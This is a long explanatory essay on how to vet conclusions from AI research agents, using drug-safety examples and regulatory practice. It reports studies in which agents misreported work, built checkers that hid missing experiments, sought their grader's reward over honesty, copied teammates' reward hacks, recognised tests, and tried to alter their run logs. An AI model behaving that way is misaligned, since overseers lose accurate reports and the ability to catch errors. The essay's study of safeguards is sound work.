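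None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever its results. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. (Many papers had more than one fault.)

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed it on every paper. With only 15 papers, even the best agent's pass rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 89%.

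These numbers do not measure how often the scientific conclusions were wrong. A single fault, such as a missing log, was enough to fail a paper, even if its answer was right. When Lee and colleagues required an agent to meet only 90% of the integrity conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9, but the six weakest agents still passed on none.

GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, including its own. It might have favoured its own work, so I would put less weight on its lead than on the finding that none of the nine agents met the scientists' full conditions. The US Department of Energy funded the research, along with a gift from NEC Laboratories Europe, part of a Japanese electronics company.

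*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) was a smaller study that used human judges throughout. Agents attempted the problems from two machine-learning papers, and researchers who had written those papers rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew they were reading agents' work and could compare it with their own papers, which may have made them harsher, but their criticisms were specific. Viet Nguyen objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

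That mistake would be dangerous in the liver report, where an agent that found three studies reporting no liver damage might conclude that the compound doesn't cause any.

### One agent, 79% or 25%

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more work than any of these audits because the company's researchers use coding agents every day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, compared with 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

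The differences between kinds of work were larger. From August 1 to October 18, OpenAI estimated the agents' success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

Suppose a company gives its agent 80 monitoring tasks and 20 serving tasks. At those rates, the overall success rate would be:

0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 68%

If the company instead gave the agent 20 monitoring tasks and 80 serving tasks, the rate would be 36%, even though the agent was the same. Neither rate would be a good guide to how well it does either kind of task. Kosmos's 79.4% has the same problem, since only 19 of the 102 statements were syntheses. If half the statements had been syntheses, and the rest had been divided equally between data and literature, the overall figure would have been about 71%.

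A regulator avoids this by asking for evidence about one context of use. For the liver report, that would be a success rate for conclusions about liver damage drawn from early evidence, which none of these studies includes.

OpenAI's figures are also limited because the company estimated them from its own work. It cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise since March may not be due to improvement alone. An agent can also complete a task but reach a false conclusion. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

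Readers also need to know which outcomes a success rate leaves out. OpenAI's previous report, from September, excluded uncertain outcomes from its success charts, as The Rundown AI noted. If an agent succeeds on 40 tasks, fails on 20 and leaves 40 uncertain, excluding the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 67%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

### Mistakes that repeat

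A company could run an agent several times and trust the majority result if the agent's mistakes were random. Some of the variation between runs is random. Mitchener and colleagues warn that independent runs of Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries, and that small changes in the wording of the goal can change the direction of a run.

Much of the evidence points to systematic errors, which would recur if Kosmos were run again. Independent evaluators noticed that Kosmos's claims tend to be too strong, and Mitchener and colleagues think it often treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

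Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found the agent too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Running the checker again would have given the same result, but comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

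Edison's confirmation of two of the seven discoveries has a related weakness. The team gave its own data-analysis agent each claim and the same data, and all five runs supported the claim in both cases. Repetition guards well against random slips, but not against a misunderstanding repeated in all five runs. The team also tested both claims on other groups' data, which is stronger evidence, but it used the same agent for that analysis.

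A single error can also affect several conclusions. On October 7, a day after releasing its mathematical papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because one sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the conclusions it rates as 90% certain turn out to be true. With such a system, a company could focus its checking on the uncertain conclusions. None of the audits described here compares stated confidence with accuracy for scientific conclusions, which is a serious gap.

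The indirect evidence is discouraging. Kosmos overstates its claims, while David Africa, who reviewed the other agent-written machine-learning paper, found that its heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done. Readers can't tell which statements to check first if an agent is always confident or always hedges.

There is also older evidence that training can damage calibration. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the probabilities the model gave to its answers on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely at first, but much less closely after the training that made it a better assistant. Current models may behave differently, so a company has to measure calibration for the version it uses.

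Suppose the company collects 100 of its agent's past conclusions and finds the following.

| Stated confidence | Conclusions | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 31 | 78% |

The agent is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second. More importantly, its confidence hardly distinguishes good conclusions from bad ones. Subtracting ten points from every "90%" would correct the overconfidence in the first row but wouldn't help anyone decide which conclusions to check.

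### What a competent reader can see

Nguyen could find the faulty inference by reading the paper, because it contained both the evidence and the conclusion. The most common faults in *Into the Unknown* are text that doesn't match the code and experiments that never ran, which a reader can find only by opening the code and the logs.

Checking an AI system's conclusions can take a long time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how evaluators of the AI Scientist, an earlier research system, spent hours tracing code and logs to find out what it had actually optimised in a project on energy efficiency. The paper proposes that a research agent should count as auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. Kosmos moves towards this by linking each statement to a source. But Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether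 a claim is accurate, new and important, so a scientist still has to read the linked source.

AI systems can help with this checking. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested automated checkers on errors in policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and by July 2026 the best checker found 99% in papers with a single error. The 99% figure doesn't include false alarms, which the researchers measured separately with a different model.

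False alarms can be a serious problem outside a benchmark. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them, as the computer scientist Durrett (2026) reports in *In defense of astrophysics*. The first was a claim that simulations match observations of how galaxies' chemical composition changes. Torrey thought the claim was a little generous but supported by evidence, and he found the AI system's correction barely readable. Durrett concludes that the AI system was wrong about many of the supposed errors.

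Torrey chose familiar papers, knew that an AI system had made the accusations, and had co-written one of the papers involved in the dispute, so the check can't show what share of the 872 are false. But it does show how much the reader's expertise matters. An astrophysicist could quickly dismiss the first accusation, which most other people would have had no reason to doubt.

Checking seems to work better when the checker runs the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 936 agents shared their studies for twelve weeks and could test one another's results by computer. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many mistakes remained. Nobody can check the liver report's main conclusion by running code.

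### How the record compares with accepted simulations

Simulated heart cells predicted whether drugs were dangerous with 89% accuracy, close to the 85.5% that the AI agent Kosmos achieved in data analysis. Researchers asked the heart-cell model the same question about 62 drugs for which they knew the answers, so 89% is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on the next similar drug. Kosmos's 85.5% is a much weaker guide to its next statement, because it comes from 55 different statements about different data.

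Researchers could also compare the heart-cell model with the rabbit experiments it might replace, but the Kosmos audit included no statements by human scientists. Nobody knows, therefore, whether 79.4% is better or worse than a good laboratory would have done with the same data. This missing comparison is the best defence of AI agents against the poor scores, because human research can be unreliable too. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 psychology studies, nearly all of which had reported a significant effect, and found a significant effect in only 36% of the repeats. But the project collected new data, which is a harder test than reanalysing the old data, so its figure can't serve as the human comparison for Kosmos.

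Agents also change much faster than simulations. The insulin simulator kept its basic structure for years while developers compared it with patients and corrected it. The Kosmos audit is only a year old. In *Into the Unknown*, the strongest agent passed the integrity check on 11 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, passed on none. The old scores may understate how well current agents perform, but a company can't claim a better score for a new version until somebody has measured it.

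A company could compare its agent with its own scientists by mixing statements from both sets of reports, removing anything that reveals the source, and having outside toxicologists check a random sample from each. If the agent's syntheses failed twice as often as the scientists', the company would know not to let them replace a scientist's judgement, even if the agent's data analyses were as good as the scientists'.

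## Guarding against evidence shaped to pass the check

A comparison like that is fair only if the agent works the same way during the test as it does in ordinary use. Engineers can assume this of a simulation, because a program that calculates blood flow solves the same equations whether or not a regulator will see the answer. The simulation standards therefore never needed a step to check for a difference. But an AI system may have learned during training to satisfy whoever scores its work.

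### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developers want will score well, but so will one that works out what the grader rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

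Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing its beliefs about both. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behaved differently, the direction of the difference would show whose preferences the model followed.

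The team applied this method to versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
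|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move, so odds give a better comparison. For the late version, the odds of a broken promise rose by this factor when the grader supposedly rewarded completion:

(0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

For the early version, the factor was only about 2.

To test whether the later versions had simply become more obedient to any authority, the team also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set four authorities against one another in pairs. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with that of any other authority. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

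This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but it comes from one training run of an older model. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the invented documents may have changed the model in other ways. A released model, which has had safety training, may behave better.

The same thing could happen with scientific reports. If a developer trained an agent on toxicologists' ratings of its reports, the agent could learn to write what toxicologists find convincing, whether or not it is true.

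### Copying a colleague's cheat

Companies often run many agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when one of them cheats. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. They were instructed not to work around a test and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

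When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could see a record of their teammates' programs, which the system had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next 172 agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of those agents cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. Among agents that saw the warning, 20% cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

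These rates don't apply to all AI systems or to all kinds of work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. In the 84 cases where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Every task was also a programming problem that no agent could solve honestly, whereas most scientific questions have an honest answer, even if it is "we don't know".

Still, a company that keeps its approved reports in a shared folder should be careful, because if reviewers approved a liver report that left out an awkward study, other agents could treat it as an example of what passes. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Starting each assessment with a fresh agent may also help. When new agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% among agents whose predecessors had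 seen no cheat.

### Recognising a test

An agent could also work more carefully when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asked them whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the measure used in the breast-imaging trial, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

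Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act differently when they do. But evaluators already take that possibility seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

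An agent could easily recognise the benchmark of 200 older drugs, because people rarely ask for the risks of a drug that has been on the market for decades. It might then search the literature more thoroughly for those drugs than for the company's new compound, which would make its score too high.

### Reading the agent's own account

Most current models write out some of their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer can check it for signs that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. This check looked fairly dependable in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety.

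The situation had worsened by December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any working. The hardest problem solved this way had been one that would take a strong student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved one that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技.

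Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI expects the general trend to continue. Using two imperfect measures, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

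Asking the model directly isn't reliable either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The models often wrote nothing about this in their reasoning. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

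A reviewer should therefore read the agent's reasoning only to look for problems. If the agent wrote that it was leaving out a study because the study would worry the project leader, that would be strong evidence against the report. A reviewer who found no such statement would have learned little.

### Medicine's experience with interested parties

Medical regulators have always received evidence from someone who wants a particular answer, because the company that runs a drug's trials also hopes to sell the drug. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published article would have found that 48 of 51 trials,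 or 94%, favoured the drugs. In the FDA's full record, the share was 51%.

The FDA was better informed because companies had to register their trials and planned analyses with the agency before starting. It could see which trials were missing from the journals and which had changed their main outcome.

Regulators also send inspectors to the clinics that ran a trial, where they compare patients' records with the data the company submitted. In a large safety trial of the antibiotic telithromycin, run partly because of worries about liver damage, an Alabama doctor enrolled about 400 people. FDA inspectors found serious irregularities at the clinic. The doctor had fabricated data and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

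Regulators can apply these rules without deciding whether a particular company is honest. The rules are the same for everyone, and they make a biased result harder to produce and easier to notice.

### What an analysis plan pins down

ICH's M15 guideline recommends that a company write a model analysis plan before it starts modelling, and calls for a model analysis report afterwards. The plan sets out the objectives, data and methods, the checks the company will carry out, and the criteria the model has to meet.

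The company that wants a fixed dose for its infusion might write in its plan that it will simulate 1,000 patients between 40 and 140 kg and accept the dose if no more than 5% have blood levels above the range reached in the final trials. If 7% did, the company could raise the limit to 8% or drop everyone under 50 kg only if it described and justified the change in the report. The guideline, as published by the European Medicines Agency, asks for the original plan as an appendix to the report, so a reviewer can compare the two.

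The report also has to describe any data the company excluded and explain why, and the company should assess whether the exclusions could have biased the result. Reviewers can ask for the data and code, which lets them put the excluded patients back and see whether the conclusion still holds.

A footnote in the guideline leaves a gap by letting a company write its plan either before accessing the data or before performing the analysis, whichever suits the context of use. The second option is sometimes unavoidable. The fixed-dose model, for example, uses data from trials that the company finished and analysed long ago. But a plan written by someone who already knows the data offers much weaker protection, because the writer may have a good idea of which analysis will succeed.

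### Choosing among virtual patients

Simulated trials offer some temptations that real trials don't. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that researchers can remove virtual patients ad hoc, for instance because they behave in a way no living person could. Removing them is often right, since randomly sampled parameters may produce a patient with a blood pressure nobody could survive, but it can also change the trial's result.

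Suppose a company simulates an implant in 1,000 virtual patients and 60 of the implants fail, a rate of 6%. The highest acceptable rate is 5%. The company then removes 50 patients as unrealistic, and 30 of those happen to be failures:

(60 − 30) / (1,000 − 50) ≈ 3.2%

The implant now passes. Each removal might be defensible, but the company looked harder for faults in the patients who did badly.

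Even a legitimate rule for excluding patients can favour the device. The flow-diverter trial started with more than 300 aneurysm shapes and kept 82. The researchers excluded the others because of the aneurysm's structure or because the computer's grid fitted the shape poorly. Grids tend to fit awkward shapes worst, and the device might also work worst in them. Nothing suggests that the team chose its criteria for this reason. A company can avoid this problem by deciding which patients are realistic before it simulates the device in any of them.

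A company can also rerun the whole virtual trial with different random seeds and submit the best result. If the true failure rate is 5% and the company generates 20 groups of 300 virtual patients, the luckiest group will typically have only eight or nine failures, or about 3%. Nobody could run a human trial 20 times and submit the best one without leaving evidence. Still, this cherry-picking is easier to catch in a virtual trial, because a reviewer with the code can rerun the trial with a new seed.

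Tuning a model until it matches a published trial is harder to detect, because the final version may look reasonable. A reviewer would need to know how many versions the company tried, or to have results from a trial the modellers had never seen.

### Trying the safeguards on an AI agent

An analysis plan works well against a person who can try only a few analyses in a week, but an AI agent could try a thousand in an afternoon. If a drug has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of suggesting one, about 50 of the thousand will look successful. The agent, or the company, could then write a plan for one of those 50, follow it exactly and report no deviations, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the paperwork.

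This can happen without anyone intending it. A scientist might ask the agent to find out whether the drug works in any group of patients, receive one promising analysis, and believe it was the first one the agent ran.

The plan becomes strict again if the agent can't reach the real data until someone has filed the plan. The company could give the agent a copy of the data with the drug and placebo labels shuffled, let it write and test its code on that copy, and hand over the true labels only once. If the agent already has the real data, the company needs new data, on which an analysis that succeeded by luck has only a 5% chance of succeeding again.

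Open data and code work much the same way for evidence produced by AI, and they matter more, because a company can't question an AI agent about its work the way a regulator questions a statistician. A reviewer can still rerun the chosen analysis and a few obvious alternatives. If a drug seems to work only when the analysis leaves out patients over 70, the result is doubtful whether a person or an AI system chose that cutoff.

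The closest equivalent to inspecting an agent is searching its logs. Logs of what the agent did, such as its searches and the programs it ran, are more useful than its own description, provided the agent can't change them. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to alter the records of their own runs. Someone other than the agent should therefore keep the logs.

AI agents are now typically monitored by other AI agents, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. These monitors can read far more logs than people could. But a monitor is also a trained model that may have learned to please its grader, so a person should check a sample of its decisions.

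An agent is easier to inspect than a company in one respect, because its work can be rerun with a change only to what it is told about the hoped-for result. Nobody can do this with a clinic's staff. A company could have its agent run the liver assessment 20 times with a note that the project leader hopes to go ahead, and 20 times with a note that the leader hopes to stop. If the agent calls the compound safe in 18 of the first set and 9 of the second, its conclusion depends partly on what the reader wants. If the results are the same, the company has learned less, because a capable model may recognise the note as a test. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models instead of stating them in the instructions.

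### Answers that only the checker knows

Hidden questions carry over very well. The company could mix assessments to which it secretly knows the answers into the agent's ordinary work. The answers should come from unpublished experiments, so that they can't be in the training data. If the agent shapes one report in ten to please the reader, 20 such questions have a good chance of catching it at least once:

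1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the agent recognises half of the hidden questions as tests and behaves well on those, the chance of catching it misbehaving falls to 65%. The hidden questions should therefore have the same format, length and untidy background files as real ones.

Drug regulators could do this on a larger scale. They hold unpublished results from many companies, and before accepting evidence from a developer's agent, they could test whether it can predict some of those results. They would have to protect the companies' trade secrets, so they might need to run the agent on their own computers.

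Independent repetition also works whatever the agent was aiming at, as long as the second team receives the question and the raw data but not the first report. Vaid's results are a good reason to be strict about this. A second agent that can see the first one's approved answer may copy its method, and a second opinion adds less when it is less independent of the first.

### Who is responsible

The doctor in the telithromycin trial had a medical licence and a reputation to lose, and went to prison for several years. An AI system has no licence, reputation or freedom to lose, so the law can punish only the people and companies that use it. Winter (2026) warns in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

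Retraining is the closest substitute for punishing a model, but it can backfire. Vaid cites earlier research in which models penalized for cheating learned to hide it.

Holding the company responsible still gives it a strong reason to check the agent's work. But some of the most serious penalties depend on what people knew. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency. If the agent left out the one study that found liver damage and nobody at the company noticed, nobody has lied, so a cynical company might even prefer not to check.

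Regulators could reduce that temptation by having a named person certify which checks the company carried out, as well as the conclusion. A scientist can't honestly swear that an agent overlooked nothing, but can swear that a librarian repeated the literature search on a certain date, and would be lying if no one had.

### When motives don't matter

Some scientists would say that most AI-generated evidence doesn't deserve this much suspicion. Whether the proof checker Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on why it was written. Likewise, a laboratory can measure how fast liver cells break down a compound without considering how the agent that predicted the rate was trained. On this view, people should spend their time checking results and leave it to others to theorize about what an AI system wants.

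There is a lot of truth in this. The alarming numbers also come largely from tests in which honesty meant failing the task, and other tests have gone better. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. For a low-risk decision, such as which of five compounds to make first, elaborate precautions would be more trouble than an occasional bad choice.

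But the argument depends on being able to check everything that matters. Even with a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, because an agent rewarded only for Lean's acceptance could learn to prove something easier. The liver report is much further than a proof from being fully checkable. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify.

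When people can check only part of the evidence, the agent's aims affect how they should choose that part. Suppose the report cites 40 studies, the agent has misdescribed 4 of them, and a toxicologist has time to read 10. If the mistakes are accidental, any 10 give about a 70% chance of finding at least one. If the agent has learned that the toxicologist always reads the 10 most famous studies, it may describe those correctly, and the chance falls to zero. The toxicologist can restore the 70% chance by drawing 10 studies at random after the agent has finished the report.

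## Vetting an AI-generated conclusion from start to finish

Before acting on an AI report, a company needs to do more than read a random sample of the studies the report cites. The following example goes through the whole procedure in order. The case and all its numbers are invented.

Drug C is a tablet for high blood pressure, and too much of it makes patients faint. The kidneys remove part of each dose, so the drug can build up in people whose kidneys work poorly. Doctors estimate kidney function as the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. About 100 millilitres is healthy, and 30 to 59 counts as moderate impairment. The company gives an AI agent the data from five finished trials with 2,400 patients, 300 of whom had moderate impairment. The agent pools the data, fits a population pharmacokinetic model and concludes in a 12-page report that patients with moderate impairment need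 no dose change.

The table lists the steps. Checks that take little work come early, so that a bad report fails before the company uses up its one unseen trial.

| Step | What to record | What failure looks like | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the conclusion | Every claim it depends on, stated or not | A claim nobody knows how to test | If a mistake about that claim could do serious harm |
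| State question, use and risk | The ratings and the reasons for them | People disagree about which decision is at stake | Until they agree |
| Check the data | How someone drew the sample, and every error in it | Several errors of the same kind | If errors could change the result |
| Rerun the code | Versions of the code, data and AI model, and all exclusions | A different answer, or exclusions nobody can justify | Until someone explains the problem |
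| Test on new data | The prediction and the limit, filed in advance | A result outside the limit | If the new data clearly contradict the conclusion |
| Judge applicability | How many tested patients resemble each group of future patients | A group with almost no patients | Before making any claim about that group |
| Decide | The options considered and the person responsible | A limit that moved after the results came in | If nobody will sign |

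### Splitting the conclusion into claims

Nobody can test "no dose change" directly, so a pharmacologist works out what would have to be true for it to be right.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The pooled data match the original trial records | Compare a random sample of entries |
| 2. Moderately impaired patients have 25% more drug in their blood on average | Rerun the code, then test on a new trial |
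| 3. Patients tolerate an average exposure up to 50% above normal | Read the trial that compared doses |
| 4. Impaired patients are no more sensitive to the same exposure | Compare how often they faint |
| 5. The trial patients resemble those who will take the drug | Compare their kidney function, age and other medicines |

The conclusion needs all five. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be:

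0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The agent never states the fourth claim, that people with weak kidneys tolerate the same range of drug levels as other patients. It shows that drug levels stay within the range other patients tolerated and assumes the rest. A reader who checked only the claims stated in the report would have missed that assumption.

### The question, the use and the risk

The question of interest is whether the drug's label should tell doctors to lower the dose for these patients. The agent's model covers a narrower question, how much of the drug reaches the blood. ICH points out the same gap in its fixed-dose example, and Hennigs and colleagues wrote separate questions for their ventilator software and for the patient model they meant to test it on. The company should also write down both questions, because people could easily mistake a good answer to the narrow one for an answer to the broad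 one.

In the context of use, the agent's analysis would replace a dedicated study in patients with kidney impairment. The main other evidence is the trial that compared doses, so the agent's influence is high. The company rates the consequence of a wrong decision as medium, because fainting is usually brief but a fall can break a hip. It rates the overall risk as high because little other evidence would expose a mistake.

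The FDA's draft guidance on AI lists predictive models of drug levels among the uses it covers, so the agency would probably expect a credibility assessment for this analysis. The company would describe the results, and any departures from its plan, in a report that it either submits or keeps ready for inspectors.

### How many entries to check

Two of the five trials survive only as scanned paper, and the agent copied 6,000 values from them. A data manager draws 60 values at random, compares them with the scans and finds no errors. If 5% of all the values were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time:

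0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

After 60 checks with no errors, the data manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after n error-free checks is 3/n, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 checks. A single error among the 60 would have raised the bound to about 8%.

A five percent error rate across 6,000 values means 300 wrong values, which is too many for a high-risk decision. The data manager extends the sample to 300 values and still finds no errors. Checking all 300 takes ten hours at two minutes each.

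A low error rate can still hide a serious mistake if the errors have a common cause. Suppose one clinic supplied 1% of the values and the agent misread its units. A sample of 60 would miss that clinic's data more than half the time, and even a sample of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. The company should also have a computer check all 6,000 entries for impossible or unusual values, which takes seconds.

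The bound also applies only to the kind of claim sampled. Finding that the agent copied three hundred numbers correctly doesn't show that its interpretations are correct. In the Kosmos audit, interpretations were found correct far less often than data analyses.

### Rerunning the code

A statistician runs the agent's program on the same data and gets the same result. The average exposure is 1.25 times that of patients with healthy kidneys. Comparing the two groups' averages without the agent's model gives a similar figure.

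The log shows that the agent excluded 22 patients because their drug levels seemed implausibly high. Nine of them had moderate kidney impairment, so the exclusions removed 3% of the impaired patients but only 0.6% of the others. Some of those readings may have been laboratory errors, but poor kidney function would also produce high levels. The statistician puts all 22 patients back, and the ratio rises to 1.28.

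Had it risen above 1.5, the company would have stopped there. Instead it records the exclusions, adopts 1.28 as the prediction and carries on.

### What a passed check is worth

The company might now ask a second AI system to review the report. How far the company can trust that system's approval depends partly on what share of the agent's claims are true.

Suppose the company had asked the agent to go through all its drugs and report which patients need a different dose and which don't. The agent returned 1,000 claims, and 200 of them are true. A reviewer passes 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. That lets through 180 true claims and 40 false ones:

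40 / (180 + 40) ≈ 18%

So nearly one in five approved claims is false, even though the reviewer catches 95% of false claims. If 800 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same reviewer would approve 720 true claims and 10 false ones, and only 1.4% of the approved claims would be false. A company can estimate what share of its own claims are true before review by thoroughly checking a random sample.

How much a second reviewer of the same quality helps depends on how independent its mistakes are from the first reviewer's. If they are fully independent, it passes 162 of the 180 true claims and 2 of the 40 false ones, so about 1% of the remaining claims are false. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes all 220 claims again, including the 40 false ones.

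### Why two AI reviewers may share their mistakes

Several groups have measured how often AI models are wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for overlapping tests, the three supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

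The table applies such correlations to the 1,000 claims, assuming that the second reviewer is as good as the first.

| Second reviewer | True claims passed by both | False claims passed by both | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| Independent errors | 162 | 2 | 1% |
| Errors correlated at 0.07 | 163 | 5 | 3% |
| Errors correlated at 0.56 | 172 | 23 | 12% |
| Identical errors | 180 | 40 | 18% |

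Hossain and colleagues found the 0.07 figure between leading models and much smaller open ones. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so in practice one of them would be a worse second reviewer than the one assumed in the table, even though such a mixed pair looks attractive.

Agreement among many models can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. People also shared mistakes on these questions, but less than the models did.

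The result is similar for questions with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Nobody has fully explained why models make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues point out that models may share training data, training methods and blind spots, but their experiments didn't identify the cause. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so using a model from another developer as the reviewer may offer little protection. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often when they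 were wrong.

None of these studies tested reviewers of scientific reports, so 0.56 is only a rough guide to what the company should expect. But two AI reviewers could plausibly make the same mistake about Drug C. A common rule of thumb is that a drug removed mainly by the liver needs no dose change in kidney disease. The rule sometimes fails, because kidney disease can also slow the liver's removal of a drug. Two AI systems that had learned the rule from the same textbooks could both approve the agent's report for the same bad reason.

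Before relying on two reviewers, the company can measure how much their mistakes overlap by giving both the same 100 claims, which it already knows to be true or false. If each gets ten wrong and they share only one mistake, their errors look independent. If they share eight, the second reviewer adds very little. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes.

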